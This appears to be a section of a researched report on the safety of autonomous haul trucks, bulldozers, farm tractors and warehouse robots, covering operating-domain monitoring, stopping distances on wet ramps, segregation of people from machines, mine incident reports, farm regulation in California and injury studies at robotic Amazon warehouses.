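A domain limit protects people only if a person or a system notices that the truck has crossed it and the truck can then respond safely. Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the conditions a vehicle's sensors measure satisfy its specification. The check covers only what the sensors can measure, so a vehicle without a smoke detector cannot check a limit on smoke.

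In mines, people do part of this monitoring, since controllers depend on workers in the pit to report slippery roads. This works when the weather changes slowly, but at Jimblebar it changed quickly.

Osborne and Hawkins recommend monitoring a hazard directly rather than monitoring its usual cause. Rain is dangerous because it reduces friction and obscures sensors, so the system should measure friction and check the sensors. A rain gauge would miss a road that a water cart had just sprayed to keep the dust down. They say reliable technology for monitoring friction already exists, but nobody can yet forecast rain reliably for an exact spot.

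Friction is still hard to measure in advance, because the clearest reading comes once a tyre has begun to slip. The first truck to reach a slippery patch may therefore discover it by sliding. Trucks in a mine have an advantage over an isolated vehicle, because the control room could slow all the others as soon as one reported a slip.

An error in estimating friction can also cause two problems. *ODD-Centric Contextual Sensitivity Analysis Applied To A Non-Linear Vehicle Dynamics Model* (2023) points out that friction is both an attribute of the domain and a parameter in the model of how the vehicle moves. If the system overestimates friction, the monitor may wrongly register the truck as inside its domain, and control software that uses the same estimate may then plan braking that the tyres cannot deliver.

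A truck does not always have to stop when it leaves its domain. Osborne and Hawkins propose a reduced domain, in which the machine carries on with restrictions such as a lower speed. Speed limits for wet weather are a simple example. The system then has to check that the machine has slowed down. Engineers must also look for combinations of faults and conditions that are dangerous only together. In one of Osborne and Hawkins's examples, a robot can cope with darkness, failed lighting or a broken infrared camera, but it is effectively blind if all three happen at once.

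### When stopping causes a slide

The standard response to leaving the domain is a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a lower-risk state, as *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) explains. A haul truck usually stops, which tends to be safe in a mine because the traffic control software keeps other autonomous trucks out of its section. However, a truck that has lost grip on a slippery ramp needs that grip to stop.

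On a gentle downhill slope, the shortest distance in which a vehicle can stop is roughly

d = v² / 2g(μ − s)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ is the coefficient of friction and s is the slope, or the drop per metre of road. A British Columbia summary from late January describes an empty autonomous truck that slid into the opposite lane while going down a ramp at about 43 km/h. Suppose that such a ramp drops one metre in ten. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the truck could stop in about 18 metres. With 0.15, which is the minimum in the motorway example, it would need about 145 metres. At 0.1 or below, it could not stop at all until it reached flatter ground. These values are illustrations and not measurements from that mine, but slides of 60 to 120 metres are what one would expect when friction is only slightly greater than the slope.

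Braking can also cause a slide, so a truck that would have rounded a bend at a steady speed may leave its lane because it tried to stop. Tyres use the same grip for braking and steering, so a truck that brakes as hard as the surface allows has no grip left for steering. If its wheels lock, it can't steer at all. The Jimblebar data fit this, since many trucks there left their lanes after they braked suddenly for an object or lost the network, which made them stop. It is unclear from the British Columbia summaries whether the trucks were braking when they slid.

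Limits that appear separate are therefore connected. Heavy rain can cause a false detection, the false detection can cause hard braking, and the wet road can turn the braking into a slide. To prevent this, the mine has to slow the trucks before they need to stop. Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so a truck at half the speed needs a quarter of the distance. On a ramp where the friction coefficient is lower than the slope, no speed is low enough for a truck to stop safely, so the mine has to close the ramp.

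If a truck using Hitachi's design loses its signal, it can drive to the end of its permitted section, which gives it room to slow gently. Stopping immediately is simpler and leaves less time for something else to go wrong, but it is riskier on a wet road.

### Losing and regaining the signal

Network coverage is also part of the domain. A truck can detect its loss much more easily than a loss of grip, because it only has to measure the time since the last message. Even so, trucks that lost their signal have hit things when they started moving again.

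The clearest example of a collision between driverless trucks happened at Christmas Creek in February 2019, when a truck reversed after regaining its Wi-Fi connection. No people or manned vehicles were involved, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous truck collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek*. The Queensland collision with an excavator and the 2021 near miss reported by WorkSafe Western Australia also followed a loss of communications.

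Engineers therefore need a rule for re-entering the domain as well as one for leaving it. Osborne and Hawkins recommend hysteresis, which means setting different thresholds for exit and return. Their example is a robot whose limit is a light level of 11 lux. When clouds pass quickly, the light may cross that level repeatedly, and without a gap between the thresholds the robot would keep switching between normal and restricted operation. A truck might similarly need a connection that has held steady for a minute before it returns to normal operation.

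Waiting for a steady connection would not be enough by itself, because another vehicle may have parked behind the truck while it stood still, and the truck's information about its surroundings may be out of date. A safer rule would require every statement in the specification to be checked again, and might also require a person to release the truck. Public accounts do not explain why the Christmas Creek truck reversed, so it is unclear whether such a rule would have prevented the collision.

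The mine also has to maintain the network. The Western Australian code makes operators responsible for auditing the Wi-Fi, radios and positioning equipment they supply, to confirm that they meet the system builder's safety requirements. When the wireless trailer failed in the 2021 case, people at the site believed that manned vehicles had lost communications along with the trucks. A single fault can therefore cut off both a truck's instructions and its information about who is nearby.

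Nobody was near the trucks in the collisions at Jimblebar and Christmas Creek, which can explain why nobody was hurt. The narrow domain cannot be the reason, because both trucks had left the conditions they were meant to work in.

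## Keeping people and machines apart

A driverless truck that slides across an empty road injures nobody. The number of people hurt depends on where people are as well as on how often machines fail, and a simple formula separates the two:

expected injuries = H × f × p × c

H is the number of operating hours, and f is the number of hazardous failures per hour. A hazardous failure here means a movement the machine should not have made, or a stop it should have made and didn't, whatever the cause. p is the chance that a person is in the path when a failure happens, and c is the chance that contact injures them. Segregation lowers p, better sensors and software mostly lower f, and a strong cab lowers c.

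The table applies the formula to one unchanged machine at two levels of exposure. All the numbers are invented.

| | People work among the machines | People mostly stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Operating hours a year | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Hazardous failures per million hours | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that a person is in the path | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that contact injures them | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
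| Expected injuries | One every 2 years | One every 200 years |

Both mines have ten hazardous failures a year. If the machines in the second mine failed ten times as often, they would injure someone once in 20 years. Judged by injuries, they would look ten times safer than the machines in the first mine, which would fail less often. Injury counts therefore cannot show how well a machine drives without a measure of exposure. None of the comparisons from BHP or Rio Tinto includes exposure.

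The formula is easy to misuse, because p is the chance that someone is in the path at the moment of failure. That can be much higher than the share of time people spend near the machines, especially if a fault brings them there.

### Taking the driver out of the cab

When a mine goes driverless, the driver leaves the cab, the mine keeps other people out of the trucks' way, and the software may drive better than a person did. All three lower the number of injuries, so a drop in injuries alone doesn't show that the software drives better.

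Removing the driver could by itself account for much of the gain. NIOSH's *Haul Trucks Can Kill!* (2020) summarises how 152 US miners died in haul truck accidents between 1995 and 2014. About 76% were truck drivers, and the rest were working nearby. About 42% died because the driver lost control, such as by speeding, missing a turn or backing over a drop. Another 11% jumped or fell from a runaway truck.

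If these trucks had crashed in all the same places with no driver aboard, deaths would have fallen from 152 to about 36, a drop of three-quarters, without any improvement in driving. A mine could get much the same result by having people drive its trucks by remote control.

The real gain would probably be smaller. Driverless trucks still need technicians, who take on some of the drivers' risk of climbing on and off. At least 35% of the people who died were not wearing a seat belt, so a mine with manual trucks that strictly enforced seat belt use would have had fewer deaths to prevent. The US figures also include many small stone quarries, while most driverless trucks work in large mines.

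*Why do haul truck fatal accidents keep occurring?* (Bellanca, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) classified 91 fatal accidents from 2005 to 2018, a period that overlaps with the NIOSH figures. In 54% of them, a truck hit something in its surroundings or went over an edge. Trucks struck people in 15% and other vehicles in 9%. The paper also lists measures that could have made the accidents less severe. All the segregation measures on that list are forms of remote operation, so the paper counts taking the driver out of the cab as a way of keeping people and machines apart.

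Sometimes autonomy protects operators simply by keeping them away from the machine, regardless of how well it drives. Staff at an underground mine told Haight and Burgess-Limerick about a rock fall that buried and destroyed a drill while it was working autonomously and its operator was somewhere else.

When trucks have no drivers, the remaining risk of death is mostly to other people in the mine. Their safety depends on how well the mine separates them from the trucks and on whether a truck can stop when that separation fails.

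### Exclusion underground and mixing in the pit

Underground metal mines come closest to full segregation. Their loaders scoop up broken ore, carry it along a tunnel and tip it out. More than 50 mines have installed semi-automated loaders since 2006. An operator in a control room fills the bucket by remote control, and the loader then drives to the dump and back by itself. While it works, mines normally keep everyone on foot and all other machines out of the area. The Finsch diamond mine in South Africa, an early user, kept unauthorised people out with an access control system.

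Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from these loaders and think isolation is probably part of the reason. They do not give operating hours, so readers cannot calculate an injury rate. The loaders are still a useful comparison with the pits, because a loader's ability to recognise a person hardly matters if nobody can enter the area where it works.

Even so, a locked gate does not protect anyone who is still inside the closed area. Some of these areas contain several working faces, and people have started automated equipment at one face while colleagues were still at another.

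Keeping people out entirely is also inconvenient. When Northparkes, an Australian mine, prepared to automate its loaders, staff realised that they would lose access to the sections where loaders were running and to anything beyond them. This affected many other jobs. In return, the loaders could keep working through blasting and shift changes.

A pit is much harder to close off. Excavators have operators on board, roads need grading and watering, and the layout changes as digging proceeds. The Western Australian code of practice advises mines to separate autonomous fleets from manned work where possible. One of the state's senior inspectors has gone further and encouraged a move towards "zero entry mining", according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly. For now, most surface mines instead control how people and autonomous machines share the site.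 Fortescue, for example, admits only specially fitted vehicles and trained people to its autonomous zones.

People also have work to do near the trucks. Pascoe et al. (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 workers at a Western Australian mine. Their remaining tasks included clearing objects the trucks had detected and calling trucks in to load. At the new Australian coal mine where manned and autonomous trucks share the main roads, staff said the greatest challenge was how much training everyone on site needed.

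Managed mixing therefore relies on people following rules, and miners often broke rules before automation arrived. Bellanca and colleagues found compliance failures, mostly failures to follow procedures, in 84% of the fatal accidents they studied. A mine that depends on transmitters, permits and give-way rules separates people from machines less securely than one with a locked tunnel.

### Manned vehicles in a truck's path

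Western Australia's public incident summaries show this weakness. The most common type of autonomous truck incident was a manned vehicle, such as a bulldozer, grader, water cart or light vehicle, entering a truck's permitted path. Seven of these 18 incidents ended in a collision.

Seven in 18 probably overstates the risk of any one encroachment. A driver who strays into a truck's path for a few seconds may never file a report, so the database likely contains the worst cases.

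Several of these drivers had a screen showing the trucks' routes. In March 2016, a water cart driver saw a truck on the screen, decided there was enough room and carried on. The truck braked when it detected the cart, but its wheels locked and the two collided. One night in 2019, another water cart driver misread a truck's position while a lighting tower was shining into the windscreen, and stopped three metres from the truck.

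The screen can contribute to near misses. In 2015, the driver of a light vehicle was zooming out to find a truck's permission line when he saw its headlights turn towards him. Both vehicles braked and stopped between five and ten metres apart. In another near miss, the screen was between the front seats, so the driver had to look away from the road to read it. The vehicles stopped about four metres apart.

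The trucks' obstacle detection and brakes helped prevent collisions in the near misses, but the separation between the vehicles had already failed by then.

The mine can also cause an encroachment by changing the roads. WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* describes the accident at the unmarked turning loop, which happened at Jimblebar in August 2014. During a night shift, a controller directed a truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. A water cart was coming the other way, and its driver did not know the truck would turn. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The water cart driver had minor injuries.

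The truck had followed a route that the mine had released for use. The regulator blamed poor control over changes to the roads in the software, along with the driver's incomplete awareness of the truck's path. A sign on the ground might have prevented the collision, while better obstacle detection might have reduced the damage.

Digging can also change a truck's lane. At Jimblebar, the machines that cleaned up around the excavators had the most recorded incidents of any manned equipment. A new lane could appear in a bulldozer's work area while the operator was looking elsewhere.

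Encroachment also causes accidents in manual fleets, so it is a hazard of haul roads in general, and automation has not removed it. WorkSafe WA's *Haul truck collides with light vehicle in a designated controlled area* describes supervisors who saw an empty truck leave a single-lane area and assumed it was safe to go in. They did not follow the entry procedure, and a loaded truck hit their vehicle as they were leaving.

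These encounters can also kill, because a light vehicle offers little protection from a haul truck, whether or not the truck has a driver. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) reports that a worker died on 24 July 2026 after a haul truck and a light vehicle collided at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland. The inspectorate's summary does not specify whether the truck was manned or autonomous, so the death is not evidence for or against automation.

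### Boundaries that were wrong or missing

Mines also confine machines with digital boundaries, but a machine can stay within its boundary and still endanger people. In May 2018, a Western Australian mine updated an autonomous drill's boundary so that the drill could move to a new area, but the new boundary was wrong. The drill crossed a line of cones and came up behind a manned drill, and workers who saw it called the control room. The autonomous drill stopped about 15 metres away.

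A worse case occurred a year later at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, where three semi-autonomous bulldozers were pushing waste rock, each in its own strip of ground. A trainee supervised them from a control trailer, under instruction from an experienced operator. A manned excavator was working along the rock face behind the strips, and a bank of earth should have separated it from the bulldozers.

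The bank was missing behind one strip. As the excavator moved past the gap, a bulldozer reversed into the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways. The bulldozer then hit it several more times, because the software was still directing the bulldozer to a programmed position. It stopped 14 seconds after the first contact, when the control system detected that its tracks were slipping. The excavator operator was uninjured, probably largely because his machine weighed 120 tonnes. He had no means of stopping the bulldozer himself, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Dozer and excavator collision*.

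The area had two electronic boundaries, but neither could have helped because the excavator was already inside both. One raised an alarm if a vehicle crossed it from outside, and the other stopped any bulldozer that tried to leave. The excavator had no equipment to show its position to the bulldozers, and a damaged sensor had disabled its other positioning system. The trainee was busy with a fault on a different bulldozer, and the excavator operator believed all three bulldozers had moved away during his meal break.

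The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) traces the problem to the mine's risk assessment. The mine had considered collision avoidance equipment for manned machines but decided that it was not reasonably practicable. It started with one semi-autonomous bulldozer in 2015 and had four by 2018, but did not assess whether the extra movement required extra controls. The regulator also warned that people often assume their controls are adequate because they know of no earlier accident, but that is weak evidence if nothing has yet tested those controls.

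After the collision, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that raises an alert when a bulldozer comes within 25 metres and stops the bulldozer at 20 metres. Everyone who enters the area must now carry a device that can stop all the bulldozers within 400 metres. The regulator says that with these measures the mine no longer needs the banks of earth.

This is good evidence that engineering can replace some physical separation. Keeping people and machines apart then depends on equipment that every excavator and every person inside the area must have, and that someone has to maintain.

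### People who approach a stopped machine

Some of the most dangerous moments come after a machine has stopped safely. WorkSafe WA's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* explains why two trucks drove off as operators tried to board them in December 2019, after the wireless trailer failed.

Manned vehicles near the trucks had lost their signal, and the system had responded by projecting a safety bubble that kept the trucks away. Everyone thought the trucks themselves had lost signal. Staff then deactivated the manned vehicles as a precaution. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and began moving to resume their previous job. One operator got into the cab and took control, while the other stepped out of the way.

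A light on each truck showed that it was only waiting and that nobody had suspended it, but the operators did not notice. The trucks could not detect that someone was about to board. The regulator suggests that earlier communications trouble at the mine may have made people less alert to the danger.

The Queensland truck that reversed into an excavator after an outage was working at the Goonyella coal mine. When communications failed, the excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. When communications returned, the operator could not swing the boom clear in time. The collision probably happened in August 2023. *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* (2023) appeared in Australia's Mining Monthly that November, and the magazine's longer, undated article gives the date as "August last year".

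The Queensland inspectorate found no defect in the equipment and told mines to review how they restart after an outage. The mining union called the event a failure of the safety systems and argued that no vehicle should operate with a worker on the ground nearby. Both may be right, because equipment can meet its specification and still be part of a system that starts a truck at the wrong time.

A driver in the cab does not guarantee a better result. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Haul truck collides with an excavator* (2025) describes a manned truck in New South Wales that reversed into the side of an excavator's cabin in February 2025 because its driver thought he had spoken to the excavator operator but had been talking to someone else. Autonomous trucks do have a particular weakness when reversing, though. People in the industry told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the trucks' object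 detection is not effective in reverse, and that trucks have hit obstacles behind them as a result.

Recovery work can greatly increase the expected injuries, even when visits to the machines are rare, because failures are more likely during those visits. In the invented mine where people mostly stay out, a person was in the path in one failure out of 1,000. If one failure in 50 also happens while someone is standing beside the machine to recover it, the overall chance that a person is in the path rises to about 2.1%, and the expected injuries rise from one every 200 years to about one every ten.

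A mine can reduce this risk by keeping people away from a faulty machine until staff know what it will do. When workers at another Western Australian mine noticed smoke coming from an autonomous truck, pit control directed it to park away from the main haul road. The mine stopped operations, set up an exclusion zone and used firefighting robots, as SafetyLine's *Robotic firefighting technology contains potential truck fire* reports.

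### Harm when every component works

A machine can only hurt people near it, so the serious incidents were bound to involve a failure to keep people and machines apart. Less predictably, the machines were often following their instructions. The drill at the wrong boundary, the truck on the unmarked loop and the bulldozer at Wilpinjong all went where people had sent them.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick single out two cases in which every component worked as designed. One is the 2019 boarding incident. The other happened in October 2018, after an autonomous truck had stopped on a ramp and the mine had opened a single lane for other trucks to pass. A worker who came to recover the truck started it and drove it up the ramp into the path of a second truck, and the two collided.

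Each part of the system behaved normally, but the combination was unsafe. The worker's truck did not broadcast its position until some time after it started, so the second truck had no information about it. The worker could not see the second truck approaching from behind, and nothing in the cab warned that the worker's own truck was not yet broadcasting.

Saying that nothing failed is somewhat generous to the designers. A truck that can be driven before other trucks receive its position has a design flaw, even if it matches its specification. Its makers could have kept the brakes on until the position signal was working. The truck's design and the recovery procedure both contributed to the accident, and an investigator who looked only for a broken part would miss both.

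Analysts can look for unsafe combinations with other methods, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They start with the instructions that people and software can give, and work out when each would be dangerous. For example, deactivating a light vehicle is normally harmless, but it is dangerous if that vehicle is the only thing holding a truck still and someone is climbing aboard. *Predicting Human-System Interaction Risks Associated with Autonomous Systems in Mining* describes workshops in which mining professionals tried STPA and three other techniques. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, each technique revealed hazards but had weaknesses, so a combination may work best.

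### Over-trust in a mixed fleet

Segregation can also weaken because the trucks are good at stopping. Drivers in a pit who over-trust an autonomous truck, relying on it to do more than it can, would take risks in front of it that they would never take in front of a human driver.

Rio Tinto says its trucks stop automatically when they detect an approaching passenger vehicle. Drivers who see this every day may reasonably conclude that they do not need to give way. But most of their experience will come from dry roads, and they may need to give way when the road is wet.

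Over-trust can cancel an improvement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a truck fails to stop for one in 100 vehicles that cut in front of it, and an upgrade reduces this to one in 1,000. If drivers notice and cut in ten times as often, the mine will have as many failed stops as before, even though engineers who tested the truck alone would report a tenfold improvement.

There is little direct evidence of over-trust. The strongest example is the unreported near miss of 2018. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect over-trust there because they find it hard to believe that the driver failed to notice a haul truck so close. But the public summary contains no explanation from the driver, who may have misjudged the junction and kept quiet afterwards. One ambiguous incident also cannot show how common over-trust is.

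The mechanism is plausible enough for mines to look for it. The trucks' recordings would reveal it if someone checked how often manned vehicles pass close in front of the trucks and whether that number is rising. Collision counts would reveal it only after a truck failed to stop.

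## Control by the site owner, in mines and on farms

A mine that found drivers cutting in front of its autonomous trucks at a junction could retrain the drivers, fit alarms in their vehicles or rebuild the junction. It could do this on its own authority because it controls the site. A narrow operating domain and segregation both depend on that control, because someone has to maintain the roads and enforce the exclusion zones.

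An owner's control of a mine or farm combines several powers that may belong to different people on other kinds of site. The table compares a large mine with a typical family farm.

| Power | Large open-pit mine | Family farm |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the environment | Builds, grades and closes its own roads | Can clear or mark obstacles, but has to work with the land as it is |
| Admit or refuse people | Gates, permits and transmitters | Often no gates, and some people may have a right to cross |
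| Train and discipline people | Everyone who enters must follow site rules | Few staff, and little authority over visitors |
| Stop all work | A control room can halt the fleet | Can stop its own machines, if the phone has a signal |
| See all the data | Has records from trucks, network and staff | Often relies on the manufacturer's app |
| Answer for harm | Mainly the mining company | The farmer, perhaps with a contractor, dealer or manufacturer |

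Answering for harm is really a duty, but it gives an owner a reason to use the other powers well.

The owner of a large mine controls nearly everything on the site. After a bulldozer hit an excavator at Wilpinjong, the mine changed the equipment on its excavators and required everyone entering the area to carry a stop device. Neither change would have worked if another company had controlled who came in. Even so, a mine owner can't control the rain, the manufacturer usually controls the software, and contractors employ some of the workers.

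Mining companies have also influenced the rules they work under. In Western Australia, they approached the regulator early to help establish the state's code of practice, according to *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021). Mine operators in Canada's oil sands have called that code "the Bible" for operating autonomous equipment safely. The companies that helped establish it probably understood the hazards better than anyone, but they also had to pay for whatever it required.

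Devitt and colleagues explain that Australian law requires companies to reduce risk through engineering before they rely on people's behaviour. The site owner's power to rebuild a junction is therefore more useful than its power to discipline drivers who misuse it, though many of a pit's controls still depend on behaviour.

### What a farmer controls

U.S. Sugar runs its farmland more like a mine than most farms do, with staff it can train, a control room and the money to change its fields to suit autonomous machines. The company farms 255,000 acres (about 1,000 square kilometres) in Florida. It says it uses five driverless John Deere tractors to prepare and cultivate sugarcane fields around the clock (Power Progress, *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet*, 2026). One operator in a central command station is to oversee several tractors at once. The company tested the technology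 for 18 months and plans to extend it to all its land over the next decade.

Most farms have much less control over their sites. West Bureau Farms, a family business in Illinois, lets a Deere tractor run overnight on its own, according to TechTarget's *AI and robotics yield bumper crops down on the farm*. A family may own its fields outright and still have little control over who is in them. Children live on the farm, contractors come and go with their own machines, and livestock get through fences. In England and Wales, public footpaths cross many fields, and a farmer cannot simply close one because a tractor is working.

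People in the industry disagree about how controlled a field is. On a panel reported in iVT International's *Industry panel charts the road ahead for off-highway autonomy*, Stefano Fiorati of the machinery maker CNH called it a defined environment, unlike a construction site, where the machines keep changing the ground they drive on. A John Deere manager, writing in TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, compares a modern farm to a factory without a roof, because weather, soil and crops keep changing. Both descriptions are reasonable. The field's fixed boundary makes it easy to plan a route, but the farmer has much less control over what crosses it.

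Farmers may not fully control the machine either. In 2025, Agri-Pulse covered the first meeting of a Californian advisory committee on autonomous tractors. A state safety engineer there asked how anyone could review a tractor's safety when its cameras and lidar came from different manufacturers. Each part might pass its own tests without anyone checking how the parts work together. The committee also discussed the "right to repair", a long-running argument over whether farmers may fix their own equipment. John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expects autonomy to make that argument more important.

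Even the power to stop work is weaker on a farm, because a mine builds and maintains its own wireless network while a farmer usually depends on a phone company. In a report summarised in FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds*, Hexagon, which sells technology for these machines, identifies poor mobile coverage as an obstacle. It recommends equipment that can process information on board and keep operating safely when the connection fails.

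### Farm machines at work in 2025 and 2026

Most of the farm deployments that companies have announced are small. In April 2026, the wine producer Bonterra announced a trial of six robots on 200 acres of vineyard near Hopland, California. The robots work at night, using ultraviolet lamps to control mildew. Another Californian producer, Castoro Cellars, had already used the same model in its vineyards for three seasons, and extended its use to more than 600 acres in May (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The Bonterra robots have no drivers on board, but a person in the field controls them.

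In January 2026, Kubota announced the commercial launch of an autonomous system for a narrow orchard and vineyard tractor, developed with Agtonomy (Power Progress' *Kubota unveils autonomous solution, concept robot* (2026)). Ten driverless orchard vehicles from FieldRobotics work in six regions of Italy, and the first has reached Spain. The Italian vehicles can turn at the end of a row without help, but current rules still require an operator to supervise them, according to Sözcü's *Ne mazot ne de sürücü gerekiyor*.

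There is no reliable count of how many such machines are in use. Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, told The Mendocino Voice that her office does not register, permit or inspect the machines. Bonterra's trial is the only deployment in the county that she can identify with confidence. Her office hears about new machines from growers, public announcements and field days.

Driverless farm machines have no usable injury rate because nobody has published their total injuries or operating hours. The Californian committee found almost no hard data on injuries, at home or abroad, mainly because accident reporting systems do not distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones (Agri-Pulse). Shutske writes in *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines* that data collection systems have only recently started to identify incidents involving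 farm robots.

The absence of known deaths is also weak evidence of safety, for the same reason as in mines. An engineer at Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, counted 14 deaths due to tractors between 2017 and 2022 (Agri-Pulse), or about 2.3 a year. If driverless tractors did 1% of the state's tractor work and were as dangerous as ordinary ones, they would kill someone about once every 43 years, so we could learn almost nothing about their safety from a few years without a death.

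California requires an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment. Growers say the rule needlessly exposes drivers to danger, while worker advocates want to keep it until there are better data and clear safeguards.

The rule also makes those data hard to collect. A representative of the state's winegrape growers told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted evidence from Californian farms, which growers could not legally gather. The state's safety standards board had been waiting for results from a trial by Monarch Tractor, which gave notice that it was laying off 97 workers in November 2025.

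Evidence from other states may help. Shutske told the committee that Carnegie Mellon research in a Florida orange grove had confirmed that autonomous tractors could follow their paths, detect obstacles and monitor themselves accurately (Agri-Pulse). Such a test can show that the safety functions work in that grove, but not how often a tractor will meet a person somewhere else.

Shutske therefore considers hours without an injury only a starting point. He also wants to know what a machine encountered during those hours, whether it had close calls, and how its safety functions performed. If nobody entered its fields, a tractor could work for 10,000 hours without having to stop for a person. Shutske proposes that companies pool anonymous records by task and type of sensor, such as lidar on tractors that till soil. He names construction and mining as the closest comparisons for farming, but he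 notes that they have "highly defined operating spaces", which many farms cannot provide.

### What farm machines use in place of control

Farmers cannot reliably keep people away from autonomous machines, so manufacturers try to make encounters less dangerous. They use low speeds, obstacle detection and remote supervision, and some also make the machines much lighter.

The benefit of low speed is easiest to see in the conditions Monarch proposed in its petition to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board. They included emergency stop buttons and a full stop before anyone came within 7 feet, or about 2.1 metres. On level ground, a tractor's stopping distance is roughly

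d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes, and a is its deceleration. Suppose the delay is half a second and the tractor slows at 3 metres per second squared. It needs about 1 metre to stop from 5 km/h, 2.7 metres from 10 km/h and 7.9 metres from 20 km/h. To stop 2.1 metres from someone standing still, it has to detect them from about 3, 5 and 10 metres away. These are illustrative values, not Monarch's, but they show why speed matters in an orchard, where a row of trees may hide a person until they are close. Someone walking towards the tractor would leave it less room.

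A machine's weight affects how much harm it can do when it hits someone, because its kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. Bonterra's robots weigh about 900 pounds (410 kg), roughly a tenth as much as a tractor and spray rig, so at the same speed they carry about a tenth of the energy. One option that Californian officials drafted would allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people (Agri-Pulse). AEM, the manufacturers' trade association, had lobbied against the draft. Its *California Advocacy* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the board declined to vote on the committee's recommendation and sent it back for more work. Shutske thinks a company that believes contact with a 100-pound robot is harmless should have to demonstrate it in a risk assessment.

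Stopping is usually safer in a field than on a haul road, because a tractor at working speed on level ground has little momentum compared with a loaded truck and rarely has anything behind it. The harder problem is deciding when to stop. According to the Deere manager in TechRadar, the machine has to distinguish something blowing across the field from an animal in its path. It may hit a person if it ignores too much, but if it stops for everything, it may spend much of the night waiting for someone to clear it to continue. Agni Biswas, an engineer at Danfoss Power Solutions, argued on the iVT International panel that making a system work is easier than finding the conditions in which it will fail.

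Remote supervision by a farmer is weaker than supervision from a control room, where a mine pays controllers to watch its trucks. The farmer probably has other work to do and may be asleep during a night shift, so the tractor must remain safe until someone answers its alert.

Farmers can also keep people and machines apart by schedule, sending the machines out when nobody is around. A Cal/OSHA memo allows driverless farm vehicles only when no workers are in the danger zone (Agri-Pulse), and Bonterra's night work fits this approach. But it depends on the field staying empty, and the law behind the memo protects employees. Godwin reads that law to mean that a field without employees is not a workplace, though Cal/OSHA has not confirmed this. On that reading, the agency's rules would not protect a neighbour's child who wandered into the tractor's path.

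### Warehouses with full control and a faster pace

Unlike farms, where the owner has too little control, warehouses can be used to test whether plenty of control is enough for deploying autonomous machines. Amazon designs its warehouses, decides who enters, trains and disciplines the workers, records what they do, and can separate them from robots. *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt* (O'Brien, 2019) describes wheeled robots working behind a chain-link fence, and workers who wear a belt that halts the robots when a worker has to go inside.

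*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with robots and at traditional ones, using annual records from 141 warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Severe injuries, defined as those that made workers miss days of work, were 40% lower at the sites with robots, but non-severe injuries were 77% higher.

These percentages do not cancel out, because their effect on the total depends on how common each type of injury was to begin with. If a fraction s of injuries at a traditional warehouse are severe, robots multiply the total by

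0.60s + 1.77(1 − s)

which is below 1 only when s is above about two-thirds. A warehouse where half the injuries were severe would have about 19% more injuries after automation, even though fewer of them kept anyone off work.

Both effects have plausible causes. Robots take over heavy lifting and long walks, so workers have fewer falls and broken bones. The remaining workers do a narrower range of tasks at a faster pace. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that the researchers also examined thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites described the job as less physically exhausting, but some said they had to pick items two to three times as fast. Some burned out, and others said they "zone out".

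To test whether pace was responsible, Burtch and colleagues looked at especially busy periods such as Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day. In a triple-difference comparison, they measured how injuries changed from ordinary to busy periods, compared that change between robotic and traditional sites, and checked whether the gap was larger for sprains and strains than for cuts, bruises and fractures. Sprains and strains rose disproportionately at robotic sites in busy periods. A general problem with robotic warehouses, such as poor record-keeping, would not easily explain that pattern, so the researchers attribute at least part of the extra non-severe injuries to the faster pace.

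Working with robots can injure people even if no robot touches them. Nicholas Anway, a Harvard law student, describes Candace Dixon, who stood at a station filling tall racks that robots brought to her. She lifted nearly 100,000 items in two months and badly damaged her back. Her doctor blamed the injury entirely on her job.

Earlier reporting seemed to contradict the fall in severe injuries. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020) summarises an analysis by the news organisation Reveal of internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses. Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury. If that definition included injuries that put workers on lighter duties, the two results may not conflict, because Burtch and colleagues would count many of those injuries as non-severe.

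The employer can also influence whether an injury counts as severe. In this study, a sprained wrist is non-severe if the company finds the worker light work, but severe if the worker goes home for a week. Robotic sites might have had more light work to offer, which would make the change in injuries look larger than it was. In December 2024, the US Senate HELP Committee accused Amazon of manipulating its injury data and putting speed before safety. Amazon denies that its workers have quotas, but the committee called that denial false.

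The study's data end in 2020 and cover one company, which chose where to install its robots. The study still gives good reason to doubt that owner control is enough. Amazon could rotate tasks or set a slower pace, but the robots gave it a commercial reason to do the opposite.

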